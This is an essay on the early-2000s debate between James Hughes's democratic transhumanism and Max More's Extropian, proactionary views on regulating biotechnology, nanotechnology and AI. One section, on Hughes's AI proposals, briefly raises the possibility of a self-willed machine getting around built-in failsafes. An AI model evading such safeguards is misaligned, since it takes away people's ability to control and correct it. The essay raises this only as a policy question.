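# James Hughes, the Extropians and the dispute over regulating risky technology

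## How transhumanists came to disagree about politics

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. The technologies include drugs that sharpen memory, genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom), artificial intelligence and the copying of a human mind into a computer. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom summarized the idea when he announced the first *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), saying that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to use rational methods to overcome our biological limitations.

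Transhumanism does not settle who decides whether a technology is safe enough to use, who pays for it, or who may forbid it. In the early 2000s, James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, wanted democratic states, and eventually global agencies, to regulate biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Max More's Extropy Institute and libertarian writers such as Ronald Bailey put the freedom to innovate first and distrusted both regulators and majorities. Libertarians want free markets and a minimal state, or none. Part of the dispute is how well the term fits More himself.

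### The Extropians and their fifth principle

More, born Max O'Connor, studied philosophy and economics at Oxford and moved to the University of Southern California in the late 1980s. In 1988 he and another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) writes in *The Extropian Creed* that the first issue ran to 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994. *Next Steps* (2006), the institute's closing letter, dates its founding to 1990 instead. Hughes (2002) writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the list drew thousands of subscribers and that most self-described Extropians never met another.

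The magazine covered libertarian politics from its first issue. In 1991 it published an essay by Bell on "privately produced law", an anarcho-capitalist idea in which competing firms supply even the law and no state remains.

More condensed the outlook into five principles, the fifth of which was "Spontaneous Order". His argument for it in version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (1996) is mostly about information. Complex order can arise without a designer, as it does in evolution, ecosystems, brains and free markets. No group of experts can understand a whole economy, but prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. He concluded that society was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of autonomous agents whose plans the market coordinates. He also wrote that Extropians resist a state that imposes its own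 judgment of whether a means of self-experimentation is safe and effective, which is roughly what a drug regulator does.

All this concerns risks that people take with their own bodies. It gives much less guidance on technologies whose failure would kill other people. More offered only a general statement in favour of "careful and cautious development" of those.

Hughes dates the removal of the "Spontaneous Order" principle to 2000, but More's emails place it in October 1998. More was rethinking the principle by August 1996, and a month later he planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", which would also cover free markets. In September 1998 he still wanted a "more explicit pro-market statement", because it set Extropianism apart from other kinds of transhumanism. On 11 October he wrote that markets were usually the best way of organising things, but that he no longer wanted to make that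 essential. He added that even a moneyless system would be compatible with the principles if someone could make it work. On 21 October he announced that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

The new principle in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) called for free speech, freedom to experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power. It allowed for many kinds of society but ruled out theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian states. It treated law and government as means to happiness and progress, and More dropped the remark about outgrowing democracy. He also qualified two of his earlier objections. In 1996 he was sceptical of "political solutions", in 1998 of "coercive political solutions", and the "central control" by experts that he had no use for became "coercive central control". It is hard to say how much More conceded by adding the word, since almost all regulation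 is coercive in the sense that a laboratory cannot opt out of it. An Extropian of 1998 could plainly live under a democratic government, but it is less clear whether he could approve of one that licensed nanotechnology research.

### A broader association

European transhumanists tended to be less keen on free markets than the Americans, and Bostrom gave them another organisation to join. His *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* went out by email on 2 February 1998, though Hughes puts the founding in 1997. The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and to raise awareness of the benefits "but also the risks" of the technologies. Bostrom later wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that he and his co-founder, the British philosopher David Pearce, wanted a group for people across the political spectrum, free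 of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups.

Several dozen people, including More, worked on its founding documents. The Declaration says in point 5 that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept the benefits of advanced technology from arriving, or if a disaster or war involving such technology extinguished intelligent life. Point 6 calls for forums for rational debate and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented".

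Neither of More's fifth principles, Spontaneous Order and Open Society, has anything like this. Spontaneous Order is attractive because nobody decides for the whole of society. Under Open Society, people try things out with the consent of those involved and may leave arrangements they dislike. Both principles assume that a failed experiment hurts mainly the people who chose it and that everyone else can learn from the result. Neither assumption holds if the experiment causes extinction. When extinction is possible, somebody may have to make a decision that binds people who did not agree to it, and point 6 leaves room for that.

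Hughes read point 6 as support for democracy and democratic technology policy, though it does not contain the word "democracy" and the Declaration closes by disclaiming any party or platform. The WTA's list of frequently asked questions, which he quotes, supports his reading better. In it, Bostrom and his collaborators recommended building stable democratic constitutions and extending the rule of law internationally. They also suggested that a society that finds the inequalities resulting from enhancement technology unacceptable should redistribute wealth, perhaps by covering genetic enhancements under social security, rather than ban the technology. The association, later renamed Humanity+, keeps the warning about risk and the phrase about responsible decisions in its current version of *The Transhumanist Declaration*.

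### The proposal that both camps rejected

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The article gave a wide public a much blunter answer to the problem of dangerous technology. Joy feared that engineered organisms, nanoscale machines and robots might copy themselves out of control, and that a laboratory accident could be enough to start it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and government laboratories, these technologies required mainly knowledge, which anyone can copy, and companies were developing them for profit.

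Joy rejected two alternatives. He thought Drexler's proposed nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. Flight into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. He argued instead for what he called relinquishment, which meant holding back from building the most dangerous technologies and giving up "certain kinds of knowledge" in order to do so. His precedent was the 1946 American plan to hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency, though the United Nations never adopted the plan.

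More answered in May with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to it, and unethical because the sick and the dying would suffer as a result. The WTA had already taken the same side in point 3 of the Declaration, which states that being open to new technology gives people a better chance of benefiting from it than banning it does. Hughes regarded opponents of the technologies as "neo-Luddites" whom transhumanists had to defeat politically.

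Two years after More's reply, Hughes charged that Extropians "generally dismiss any talk of catastrophic possibilities". That may have been true of much of the discussion on the list, but not of More, who granted in his 2000 reply that runaway artificial intelligence was a real danger and wanted people to think more about how to limit it. Both camps agreed that some of these technologies could be very dangerous and that nobody should abandon them, but they disagreed about who should have the authority to make them safe.

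### Hughes's essay and More's answers

On 6 January 2002, Hughes invited members of the Extropians' list to read his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). He wrote in the abstract that transhumanism had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and had adopted a militant version of that culture's libertarianism. He argued that, to reach its goals, the movement had to commit to liberal democratic institutions and to using government to address the equity, safety and efficacy of the new technologies.

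The case is largely strategic. People who oppose genetic engineering often do so because they fear that it is unsafe or that only the rich will get it. A movement committed to individual liberty alone does little to address these fears, so it will not win a mass following and may lose the legal freedom it cares about. Hughes also blamed the idea of the Singularity, the upheaval that many transhumanists expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring. He thought it appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and they had only to stay at the cutting edge and wait.

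The replies came the same day. Natasha Vita-More, an artist married to More and later the institute's president, called the opening claim incorrect and traced the movement to an international group of thinkers with varied politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, objected to the description of the Singularity as, in his words, "millennial apocalyptic". More found the essay "slanted for obvious purposes". As an example, he cited its quotation from a European who had praised a conference for more refined discussion than the Extropians' email list offered. More pointed out that people are always more refined in person than by email, and that the European had never attended an Extropian conference. He was right about this evidence, but the essay's thesis did not depend on it.

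Hughes replied on 7 January that he had expressed his democratic socialist views on the list for eight years and been "routinely flamed". He added that the essay did not speak for the WTA. He hoped the Extropy Institute would join the WTA as an affiliate, and it had done so by the time he revised the essay. The tone eased later that evening, when More distanced himself from a list member who had called Hughes a Bolshevik. More placed himself among a growing number who "may frequently sound libertarian, but are more pragmatic" and who care more about results than ideological purity.

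The description fits the change he had made in 1998. But Hughes noted that the reading list attached to version 3.0 still included Friedrich Hayek and David Friedman, the anarcho-capitalist whose ideas Bell had expounded in 1991. The description and the reading list are compatible, because someone who expects markets to work best in nearly every case will usually sound like a libertarian. Only a case where the evidence went against the market would tell the two apart.

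### What the polls can show

List members were already arguing over the libertarian label a week before Hughes posted the essay. Vita-More called it "faulty conjecture" to tie the Extropians to libertarian philosophy, and another subscriber replied that the combination had attracted him. After hearing from list members in January, Hughes conceded that the vocal libertarians might by then be a minority.

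Hughes reports that in a poll of Extropian list participants in February and March 2002, 56% chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15% held alternative views that mostly favoured a minimal state. Libertarians were a majority, but Goertzel exaggerated when he wrote that the "vast majority" wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so, because the 56% includes people who only wanted less government. More than 80% of the Extropians polled were male, and more than half were under 30.

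The WTA polled its members in 2003 and 2005. Hughes, by then its executive director, posted the results in *Politics of the WTA* (2006) to rebut the charge that the association was socialist. The groupings below are his, with the percentages added up.

| Group | Labels included | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Libertarian, European liberal, anarcho-capitalist, Objectivist, minarchist | 23% | 22% |
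| Socialist | Libertarian socialist, democratic socialist, left anarchist, communist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive | Progressive, Green, social democrat, US-style liberal, radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | Christian Democrat, conservative, far right | 4% | 2% |
| "Upwinger" or advocate of a future system | | 8% | 10% |
| Other | | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | | 15% | 12% |

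Hughes had an interest in the result, and the totals depend on how the political positions are grouped. European liberals make up 6 or 7 percentage points of the libertarian total, and many of them would not accept the label. Half of those counted as "socialists" in 2003 were libertarian socialists. But no regrouping gives any camp a majority, and the left as a whole stays under 40%.

These polls covered only members of a list or an association who chose to answer, so they are not reliable evidence about transhumanists in general. Because the questions differed, the fall from 56% to about 22% does not show that people changed their minds. It does support the view that the two organisations attracted different people. A person's political label also doesn't show what they think about a particular safety rule. "Libertarian" describes most of the Extropians' list in 2002 fairly well and their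 1996 principles very well, but it fits their principles after October 1998 less closely.

### From 2004 to 2006

In February 2004 the Extropy Institute sponsored an online Vital Progress Summit. According to its press release, *Artists for Smart Biotechnology!* (2004), the summit's targets were *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President Bush's bioethics council, and the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require restrictions on an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. The organisers promised a "ProActionary Statement". More's Proactionary Principle, which puts the burden of justification on whoever proposes a restriction, dates from the same year.

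Hughes published his book *Citizen Cyborg* in 2004 too. In it he called his position democratic transhumanism, the view that states should permit enhancement technologies, regulate them for safety and make them available to all. According to Bostrom's history, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank through which Hughes published his later writing on technology policy, began the same year.

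The Extropy Institute closed in May 2006 after a unanimous vote by its board. In its closing letter, the institute described its mission as "essentially completed" and promised further work on the Proactionary Principle. A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, also mentioned a lack of money. On 9 May, *Extropy Institute closing doors*, a post on a libertarian blog hosted by the History News Network (2006), mourned one of the most "intriguing and unique libertarian organizations", although More had taken the free market out of the institute's principles more than seven years earlier.

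## Hughes's case for democratic regulation

### Between the market and the ban

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes placed his position between two others he rejected. *Transhumanism's Vital Center* (Forman, 2005) quotes his phrase for it, "regulation between resignation and relinquishment". Resignation means accepting whatever the market produces. Relinquishment is Joy's word, which Hughes broadened to include prohibitions that either the left or the right might demand.

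Most of his programme is ordinary social democracy applied to new products. He wanted universal health care, a universal basic income and reform of gene patent laws. According to Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism* (2005), he suggested that scientists in poor countries should be free to reuse drugs that companies in rich countries had patented. He conceded that technologies for raising intelligence could make inequality worse, but he thought that much inequality already had "a biological foundation", which the same technologies could correct. A lot would therefore depend on who got access to them.

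Hughes's international plans were more radical. Ronald Bailey's review in Reason, *Trans-Human Expressway*, quotes him calling for a United Nations that could tax companies and countries and keep its own army. Under his plan, UN agencies would grow into a worldwide system for regulating technology and industry.

In a late 2004 interview with Jamais Cascio, a writer and fellow of Hughes's own institute, Hughes said that how strict regulators should be depended on who bore the risk. He wanted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test enhancements no more strictly than ordinary medicines. If a genetic change doubled the lifespan of mice but carried a 1% risk of earlier death, he would offer it to the public and let people decide. He considered human cloning unethical for the time being, because cloned animals had so many birth defects. Once the animal results improved, he would permit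 it for parents with genetic or fertility problems, and later for everyone.

Hughes called the precautionary principle a "Luddite Trojan Horse". He said that nobody objects to testing a technology before its release, but that opponents of human genetic engineering could use the principle to turn a demand for tests into a permanent ban. But when Cascio pressed him, he "completely" accepted precaution for genetically modified organisms released into the environment. He also listed artificial intelligence, nanomachines and engineered organisms among the "potentially apocalyptic risks" that governments would have to regulate.

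Hughes was fairly close to the Extropians on risks people take with their own bodies. He wanted to keep the drug regulator, which More had resisted in his 1996 principles, but he wanted it to leave many decisions to patients. He disagreed with the Extropians much more sharply about technologies that could kill people who had not agreed to the risk.

### Six reasons for libertarians

Hughes addressed libertarian transhumanists directly in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*. The essay is dated 26 December 2002, but he must have revised it later, because it describes a speech at a conference that the World Transhumanist Association's *Transvision conf* announcement places in June 2003.

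Hughes began by setting aside what he considered the best argument, a proof that social democracy makes people better off than a free market does. Such a proof would have to compare real states with a perfect market that nobody has observed, and he admitted that socialists make the same unfair comparison in reverse. He instead offered six reasons that should appeal to people who were already transhumanists.

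Hughes's most important argument concerns catastrophe. People who want markets to handle dangerous products usually rely on liability. A firm that injures others must compensate them, so it buys insurance, and the insurer charges careless firms more or refuses to cover them. This can work for a chemical leak. Hughes asked what insurance policy would cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, and how a gene therapy firm could include the cost of bioterrorism in its accounts.

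Hughes didn't explain why the system breaks down, but the reasons are clear. No insurer has enough money to pay for a global disaster. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing. And after an extinction, nobody is left to sue. If the threat of paying afterwards cannot deter anyone, somebody has to prevent the accident, and Hughes thought only governments could. He added that thinking about such scenarios had moved More himself away from libertarianism and towards preventive government policies, but he cited nothing by More to support this.

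This is an argument from principle, and it should trouble even someone who thinks markets do everything else better. But it is narrower than Hughes needed, because it supports controls on engineered microbes and self-copying machines but not national health insurance. It also shows that private insurance fails here, but not that governments would succeed.

In his January 2002 essay, Hughes made a tactical argument based on public trust, that transhumanists who offer a frightened public no regulation "cede the field to the Luddites". He gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, where he thought fraud could set back the whole field. Hughes wanted an agency that worked, although this argument alone would also support a useless one as long as it calmed people down. He wrote that enhancements "must be proven safe before being used", a stricter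 rule than the one he later gave Cascio.

Hughes made a similar case about inequality. Libertarians can answer the fear of forced enhancement by saying that everyone will choose freely, but free choice doesn't help parents who cannot afford what rich parents buy for their children. Hughes wanted national health insurance to cover genetic choice and enhancement. He also expected artificial intelligence and nanotechnology to put many people out of work, and proposed retraining, shorter working hours and a guaranteed income, since otherwise the unemployed might start smashing machines. Hughes valued equality on principle, but he presented it to this audience mainly as a condition of public acceptance. A libertarian could accept his forecast and still prefer another remedy, such as waiting for prices to fall.

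On patents, Hughes argued that overly generous intellectual property law lets companies restrict access to information and tools that other researchers need. This is a practical reason to take part in politics, but a weak argument for a bigger state, because a patent is a monopoly that the state grants. A libertarian might well agree with the complaint and conclude that the state should grant fewer patents.

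Hughes also warned transhumanists that they would need protection. Enhanced people might imagine defending themselves with weapons and superior reflexes, but they would be "severely outnumbered". This argument appeals to self-interest, but it rests on a principle of equal rights for minorities. It also requires a state that can restrain its own majority, which may be the persecutor. Hughes accepted this, and never used "democratic" to mean that the majority decides everything. He told Cascio that American courts should overturn the referendums against same-sex marriage, because basic rights, including control over one's own body and mind, matter more than other people's discomfort.

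Hughes's last argument, purely one of principle, is that libertarian transhumanists are inconsistent. They had learned from Hayek that the market is an unplanned order that allocates resources better than planners can. But Hughes argued that because transhumanism is about "replacing chance with design", its followers should not revere the market for having evolved naturally.

In that form, the argument doesn't answer More's 1996 case for markets, which rested on the information that prices carry. Someone can want to redesign his own body and doubt that a ministry can run an economy without contradicting himself. Hughes was more persuasive when he added that markets depend on laws, courts and police, and that a democracy also emerges from the separate choices of millions of people. Any merit in spontaneous order therefore applies partly to elected governments too.

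### Why bans fail, and what arms control teaches

A review in The New Atlantis criticized *Citizen Cyborg* for lacking a systematic account of what a bad person might do with the technologies. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) discusses that subject at length, and what governments should do about it.

Hughes agreed with nearly everything Joy said about the danger. Australian researchers working on a viral contraceptive had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. One researcher estimated that self-copying nanomachines could eat the Earth's biomass in about a week, but also thought they would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough to be stopped. Hughes thought even a very small chance of such an outcome justified "dramatic action".

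But he did not think that action could be a ban. Governments had never managed to ban a whole technology that also had valuable peaceful uses, and these technologies could bring cures, energy and cleaner industry. A country that kept to the ban would still need to study pathogens and nanomachines to defend itself against countries and terrorists that broke it. Without the technologies, people would also be more exposed to new diseases, climate change and asteroids, so over several decades giving them up might be riskier than developing them. He thought codes of ethics and industry self-regulation could do little more than delay the dangers.

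Hughes took his model from the regulation of nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United Nations created in 1957, oversees the safety of civilian reactors and investigates states that may be using them as cover for weapons programmes. Hughes called the agency's progress slight. The UN could not force Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate, and the United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites.

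Hughes makes an important error in his account of biological weapons when he writes, twice, that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. It never left. The convention bans the weapons but provides no means of verification, and its members had been negotiating a protocol to add some since 1995. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that on 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol but stressed that his country remained committed to the convention. At a press conference that day, transcribed in USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that the prohibitions still bound all 143 member states.

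The true story supports one of Hughes's points and weakens another. Mahley objected that inspections could expose companies' commercial secrets and would not sufficiently protect American biodefence programmes, which is the reluctance to open laboratories that Hughes describes. But Hughes also used the supposed withdrawal to argue that the need for defensive research makes bans impossible. The United States stayed in the convention banning biological weapons and continued its defensive research, which the convention allows. The need for defence is therefore a much stronger argument against giving up whole fields of research, as Joy wanted, than against banning particular weapons.

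Mahley also raised an objection that bears on Hughes's remedy. He said inspections had almost no chance of finding anything useful in countries that were cheating, because they could hide the work at sites they had no duty to declare.

### Inspection, sanctions, censorship and a tax

Hughes proposed international agreements with agencies to verify compliance and "triggers" for enforcement that ranged "from economic sanctions to military force". As a precedent, he cited trade agreements, which already obliged states to stop their own firms from violating foreign patents and copyrights or face sanctions. He also cited the Genocide Convention, but conceded that it had done little for Darfur.

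It is difficult to see how the enforcement would work against a great power. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* records that the Soviet Union kept an enormous offensive weapons programme after ratifying the convention. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Council has never used its power to investigate, and any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Hughes knew that states had refused to create a supranational force, and his answer was a popular movement strong enough to make governments and corporations put survival first.

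Hughes also wanted all this in place before any disaster. He said this was "the same way" societies had dealt with toxic chemicals and dangerous cars, but national governments made most of those rules, mostly after the harm was visible. These precedents show that regulation can make a technology safer, but not that governments will agree on it worldwide before anyone has died.

Inspectors would have a harder job than in the nuclear case, because dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology needs only a small laboratory. Hughes therefore wanted automated monitoring, including satellites to detect the heat of runaway nanomachines. He also endorsed the Harvard biologist George Church's proposal that manufacturers fit DNA-printing machines with electronic locators, program them not to print the DNA of dangerous pathogens, and sell them only to approved laboratories.

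Hughes also wanted intelligence agencies to monitor scientific publications for signs of threatening research, and regulators to list the kinds of work that needed "pre-publication review and redaction" by national and transnational authorities. The United States had set up an advisory board on such research in 2004, but it covered only federally funded laboratories, and Hughes wanted rules that covered private ones as well. He noted that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, usually a fierce defender of new technology, had joined Joy in 2005 to condemn the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

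Finally, Hughes wanted a "targeted tax" on the firms that profit from risky technologies, to pay for research into safe design and protection. Companies have little reason to invest in preventing a disaster that may never happen, because the product has few customers. Even Bioshield, a multibillion-dollar American programme to buy vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, had failed to attract drug companies.

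He contrasted this with the Price-Anderson Act of the 1950s, which gave the nuclear industry half a billion dollars of public accident insurance without making it solve the problem of waste. The example extends his earlier argument about insurance, because a government may take over the risk where private cover runs out, which gives the firm even less reason to be careful. A tax at least makes the industry pay, but it would make individual firms more careful only if the dangerous ones paid more, and Hughes gave no rate or formula.

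Hughes answered the objection that such a regime would stifle research by arguing that most twentieth-century innovation came from large university, company and military laboratories that already worked under regulation. This shows that innovation and regulation can coexist, but not how much faster the research might have gone without the rules.

### What he proposed for artificial intelligence

Hughes considered machine intelligence the most speculative of the three dangers. He expected desktop computers to match the neural complexity of the human brain within about a decade, and he thought all the computers on the internet together had already done so. He reasoned that if self-awareness arises from complex information processing, a machine with a will of its own might already appear spontaneously. The argument depends largely on that assumption, and he offered no evidence that complexity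 alone would produce a will.

This assumption shaped Hughes's policy. He worried less about a company building a dangerous system on purpose than about a mind emerging somewhere in the network. For AI research, he wrote, the idea of a "facility" is "completely irrelevant", so there would be no equivalent of a reactor to inspect. Surveillance would have to be spread through the world's information networks. The public and private groups that already fight computer viruses could work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for "self-willed information architectures". He did not describe how a scanner would recognise one. His case against inspecting facilities also depends on dangerous AI being able to run on ordinary computers anywhere, and would fail for a system that needed a large building full of specialised machines.

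Hughes observed that, apart from intellectual property law, no international rules governed the sale of computers with the potential for self-willed intelligence. The United States did restrict exports of some software with military uses, such as encryption. He thought the antivirus industry might be a model for private preparation against AI, but saw no private market for defences against nanotechnology.

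Hughes doubted that programmers could solve the problem by building in moral rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to put human welfare and obedience to humans above its own interests. A mind that can reflect on itself and learn can also change, and moral rules need interpretation in each case. Hughes expected such rules to work about as well as moral education works on people.

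Even so, he thought designers might equip these systems with "secure constraints and failsafes" in case the systems began to act on their own will. The two views are compatible if a failsafe works from outside, as a power switch does, without needing the machine's agreement. He gave no design for one and did not consider whether an intelligent machine might get around it.

Hughes was already wary of self-aware machines in *Citizen Cyborg*. Glenn (2005), in *Review of Citizen Cyborg*, quotes him as saying that they would probably threaten people more than enhanced chimpanzees would, and were less certain to be capable of empathy and morality. Hughes based rights on self-awareness rather than on being human, so a self-aware machine would have a claim to them. But he wanted to balance that claim against the duty to protect "already existing organic citizens".

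### Surveillance in an open society

Hughes admitted that these measures raise "grave questions" about freedom, but argued that open societies are also better at finding threats. He thought the main dangers came from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed regimes. In a free country, trade unions, campaigners and independent advisers can investigate what a laboratory is doing and raise the alarm.

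That is a good argument for inspecting laboratories, because inspection makes them more open. But it fits badly with review before publication, because once an authority has cut part of a paper, campaigners can't tell whether it removed a recipe for a weapon or the record of an embarrassing accident. Hughes proposed no court or appeal to check the censors. Openness at home also reveals little about the closed regimes where he saw the worst threats, so for those he had to fall back on satellites, intelligence, sanctions and force.

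The conflict is most severe for AI. Inspectors can visit a biology laboratory without monitoring its neighbours, but if there is no facility to visit, they have to monitor the networks that everyone uses. Antivirus software is a mild form of this, since the owner of a computer installs it and can remove it. Hughes would have linked the scanning to police and cyberwarfare agencies, which do much of their work in secret. An open society could perhaps tolerate such a system under strict legal limits, but he did not say what the agencies might read, how long they could keep it or who would supervise them.

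## The Extropian and libertarian case against Hughes

### The Proactionary Principle

Hughes wanted to give regulators broad power over dangerous research. Max More worked on a rule in 2004 and 2005 for deciding when anyone should use such power. More's *The Proactionary Principle* began as a draft for public comment after the Vital Progress Summit of 2004, whose keynote participants included Ray Kurzweil and Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*. It starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity".

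The draft had seven parts. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), dated 29 July, has ten, although its introduction refers to nine. On 8 November More posted a nearly final text to the Extropians' list and said he was halfway through writing a book centred on it.

| Part, as of November 2005 | What it requires | In the 2004 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the freedom to innovate | Whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it | Yes |
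| Use objective methods | Decide by science and published forecasts, with disinterested experts, review panels and someone appointed to argue the other side | Partly: science over "popular perception", and allowance for common biases |
| Be comprehensive | Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing; count lost benefits, the risks of substitutes and indirect effects | Yes, in a shorter form |
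| Be open | Consider everyone whom the decision may affect, and let them contribute | No |
| Simplify | Use methods no more complex than necessary | No |
| Prioritize and triage | Put people before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones and proven threats before hypothetical ones; then choose the measure with the highest expected value, favouring action on certain and irreversible harms | Yes, as two separate rules |
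| Apply measures proportionally | Consider restrictions only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe; allow for people's ability to adapt; match the restriction to the harm | Yes |
| Respect tradeoffs | Accept that people value things differently, and let them choose for themselves where feasible | No |
| Treat symmetrically | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and count the benefits of technology in full | Yes |
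| Revisit and refresh | Set a trigger that makes decision makers look at the decision again | No |

Some of this would improve almost any decision. In a July 2005 lecture on nanotechnology, More (2006) complained that companies and government agencies almost never appoint someone to prepare the case against a plan, and Hughes had no obvious reason to disagree. The additions also show how More's views had changed since 1996, when he rejected central control by experts. He now wanted experts to advise on particular decisions, though not to run an economy.

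But he did not say who should appoint the experts or who should make the final decision. A government agency, a company or an industry association could each follow all ten parts.

### What More had against precaution

More meant his principle to replace the precautionary principle, which exists in several versions. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only serious or irreversible damage and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

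More made six objections to the precautionary principle. Its advocates, he argued, imagine the worst about a new technology but assume that doing without it is safe. They spend money and attention on speculative dangers while hunger and infection are already killing people. They overlook the harm that restrictions do, for instance by making a country poorer and therefore less healthy. They fear synthetic chemicals, although the biochemist Bruce Ames had found that almost all our exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones. They put the burden of proof on innovators. Finally, More compared a precautionary ban to an injunction without a court, because it bypasses the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

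Most of these objections are stronger against Wingspread than against Rio. A government required to choose cost-effective measures must already consider a restriction's costs, and the Rio wording that More quoted doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone. He still called all versions inadequate. He also quoted an even stricter formula, which would forbid every new technology until science had proved it harmless, but he didn't name anyone who held it.

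More's complaint about the burden of proof also applies in reverse to his own principle. He told his 2005 audience that the principle was biased against neither innovation nor caution, yet its first part gives innovation the benefit of the doubt. That can decide the case when nobody knows how large the risk is, as is normal with a machine that nobody has built, though it matters little when there is plenty of evidence.

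The appeal to common law fails for the worst accidents because, as Hughes had argued about insurance, nobody could pay for them afterwards.

### How far More accepted regulators

In his essay for libertarians, Hughes claimed that thinking about catastrophes had led More to "endorse prophylactic government policies". More's writings from 2004 and 2005, shortly after Hughes made this claim, support about half of it.

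More did accept, as a strict anarchist would not, that governments might sometimes restrict a technology. He ends his draft by inviting people to "inspect the flowers for signs of infestation and weed as necessary". In the 2005 lecture he spoke of "self-regulation or government regulation" and asked how to get the most benefit from either at the lowest cost.

But More tolerated regulation more than he endorsed it, and he named no preventive government policy that he wanted. He argued that regulators "are not optimizers", because they may care most about building up their departments and they see dangers more easily than benefits. He listed alternatives such as industry standards, self-regulation, published report cards and pressure from ethical investment funds, and concluded that regulatory agencies, "if involved", should use his principle. The journal that published the lecture wrote in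 its introduction that new technology of course "needs to be regulated", but those are not More's words.

Hughes later made a similar claim about the whole movement. *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), a post on the rhetorician Dale Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, quotes Hughes as saying that work on catastrophic risk had helped to weaken the "anti-statist right" within transhumanism. That may well be true of others, but More is a poor example.

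More also objected to the kind of global regime Hughes favoured. He said that nobody building a weapon for terrorists would submit it to the FDA or show it to the United Nations, and that a global regulator might impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. He found the inspections that Bill Joy wanted for enforcing relinquishment "terrifying", and Hughes's 2007 proposals included similar inspections.

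More was right that terrorists will not apply for approval, but they may still need to buy equipment, and Hughes's plan to sell DNA-printing machines only to approved laboratories would make that harder. The worry that a treaty would adopt the strictest country's rules is reasonable, but the treaty could just as easily end up with the weakest rules, because countries that dislike strict rules can refuse to sign.

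### A five-year delay in numbers

A hypothetical example shows where More and Hughes disagree. Suppose medical nanomachines would save 200,000 lives a year, and a safety rule would delay them by five years. A million people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that the rule would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. Multiplying that probability by the number of people who would die gives 8 million expected deaths from the accident. The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks.

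| Chance of the accident | Expected deaths from the accident | Deaths from the delay | Fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1 million | With the rule |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | 1 million | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1 million | Without the rule |

More's triage puts proven threats before hypothetical ones, so it rejects the rule in every row, because the patients are dying of known diseases and the accident has never happened. Hughes's view, taken literally, supports the rule in every row, even at 1 in 100,000, because he thought a very small chance of such an outcome was enough to justify "dramatic action".

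However, triage is only part of More's principle. He also wanted decision makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value and to give priority to irreversible harm, which includes extinction. Both favour the rule at 1 in 1,000. In the November text, proven threats come one place ahead of expected value and irreversibility. If More meant the list as a strict ranking, the patients take priority; otherwise, he left the conflict unresolved. He would also consider restrictions only when the probability of harm is "significant", which he didn't quantify.

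More's advice on expected value also has a technical problem, because it counts a threat's probability twice. He wanted people to find the best measure by giving priority to more certain threats, but an expected value already gives an unlikely threat less weight.

Triage appealed to people who already doubted the predicted disasters. In 2007, a blogger at the economics site Econlib who had defended "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters" chose triage and symmetrical treatment as the best parts of the principle. Yet More had said in his lecture that human brains cope much better with repeated attacks than with events that happen once in a million years, and a rule that puts hypothetical risks last makes that weakness part of policy.

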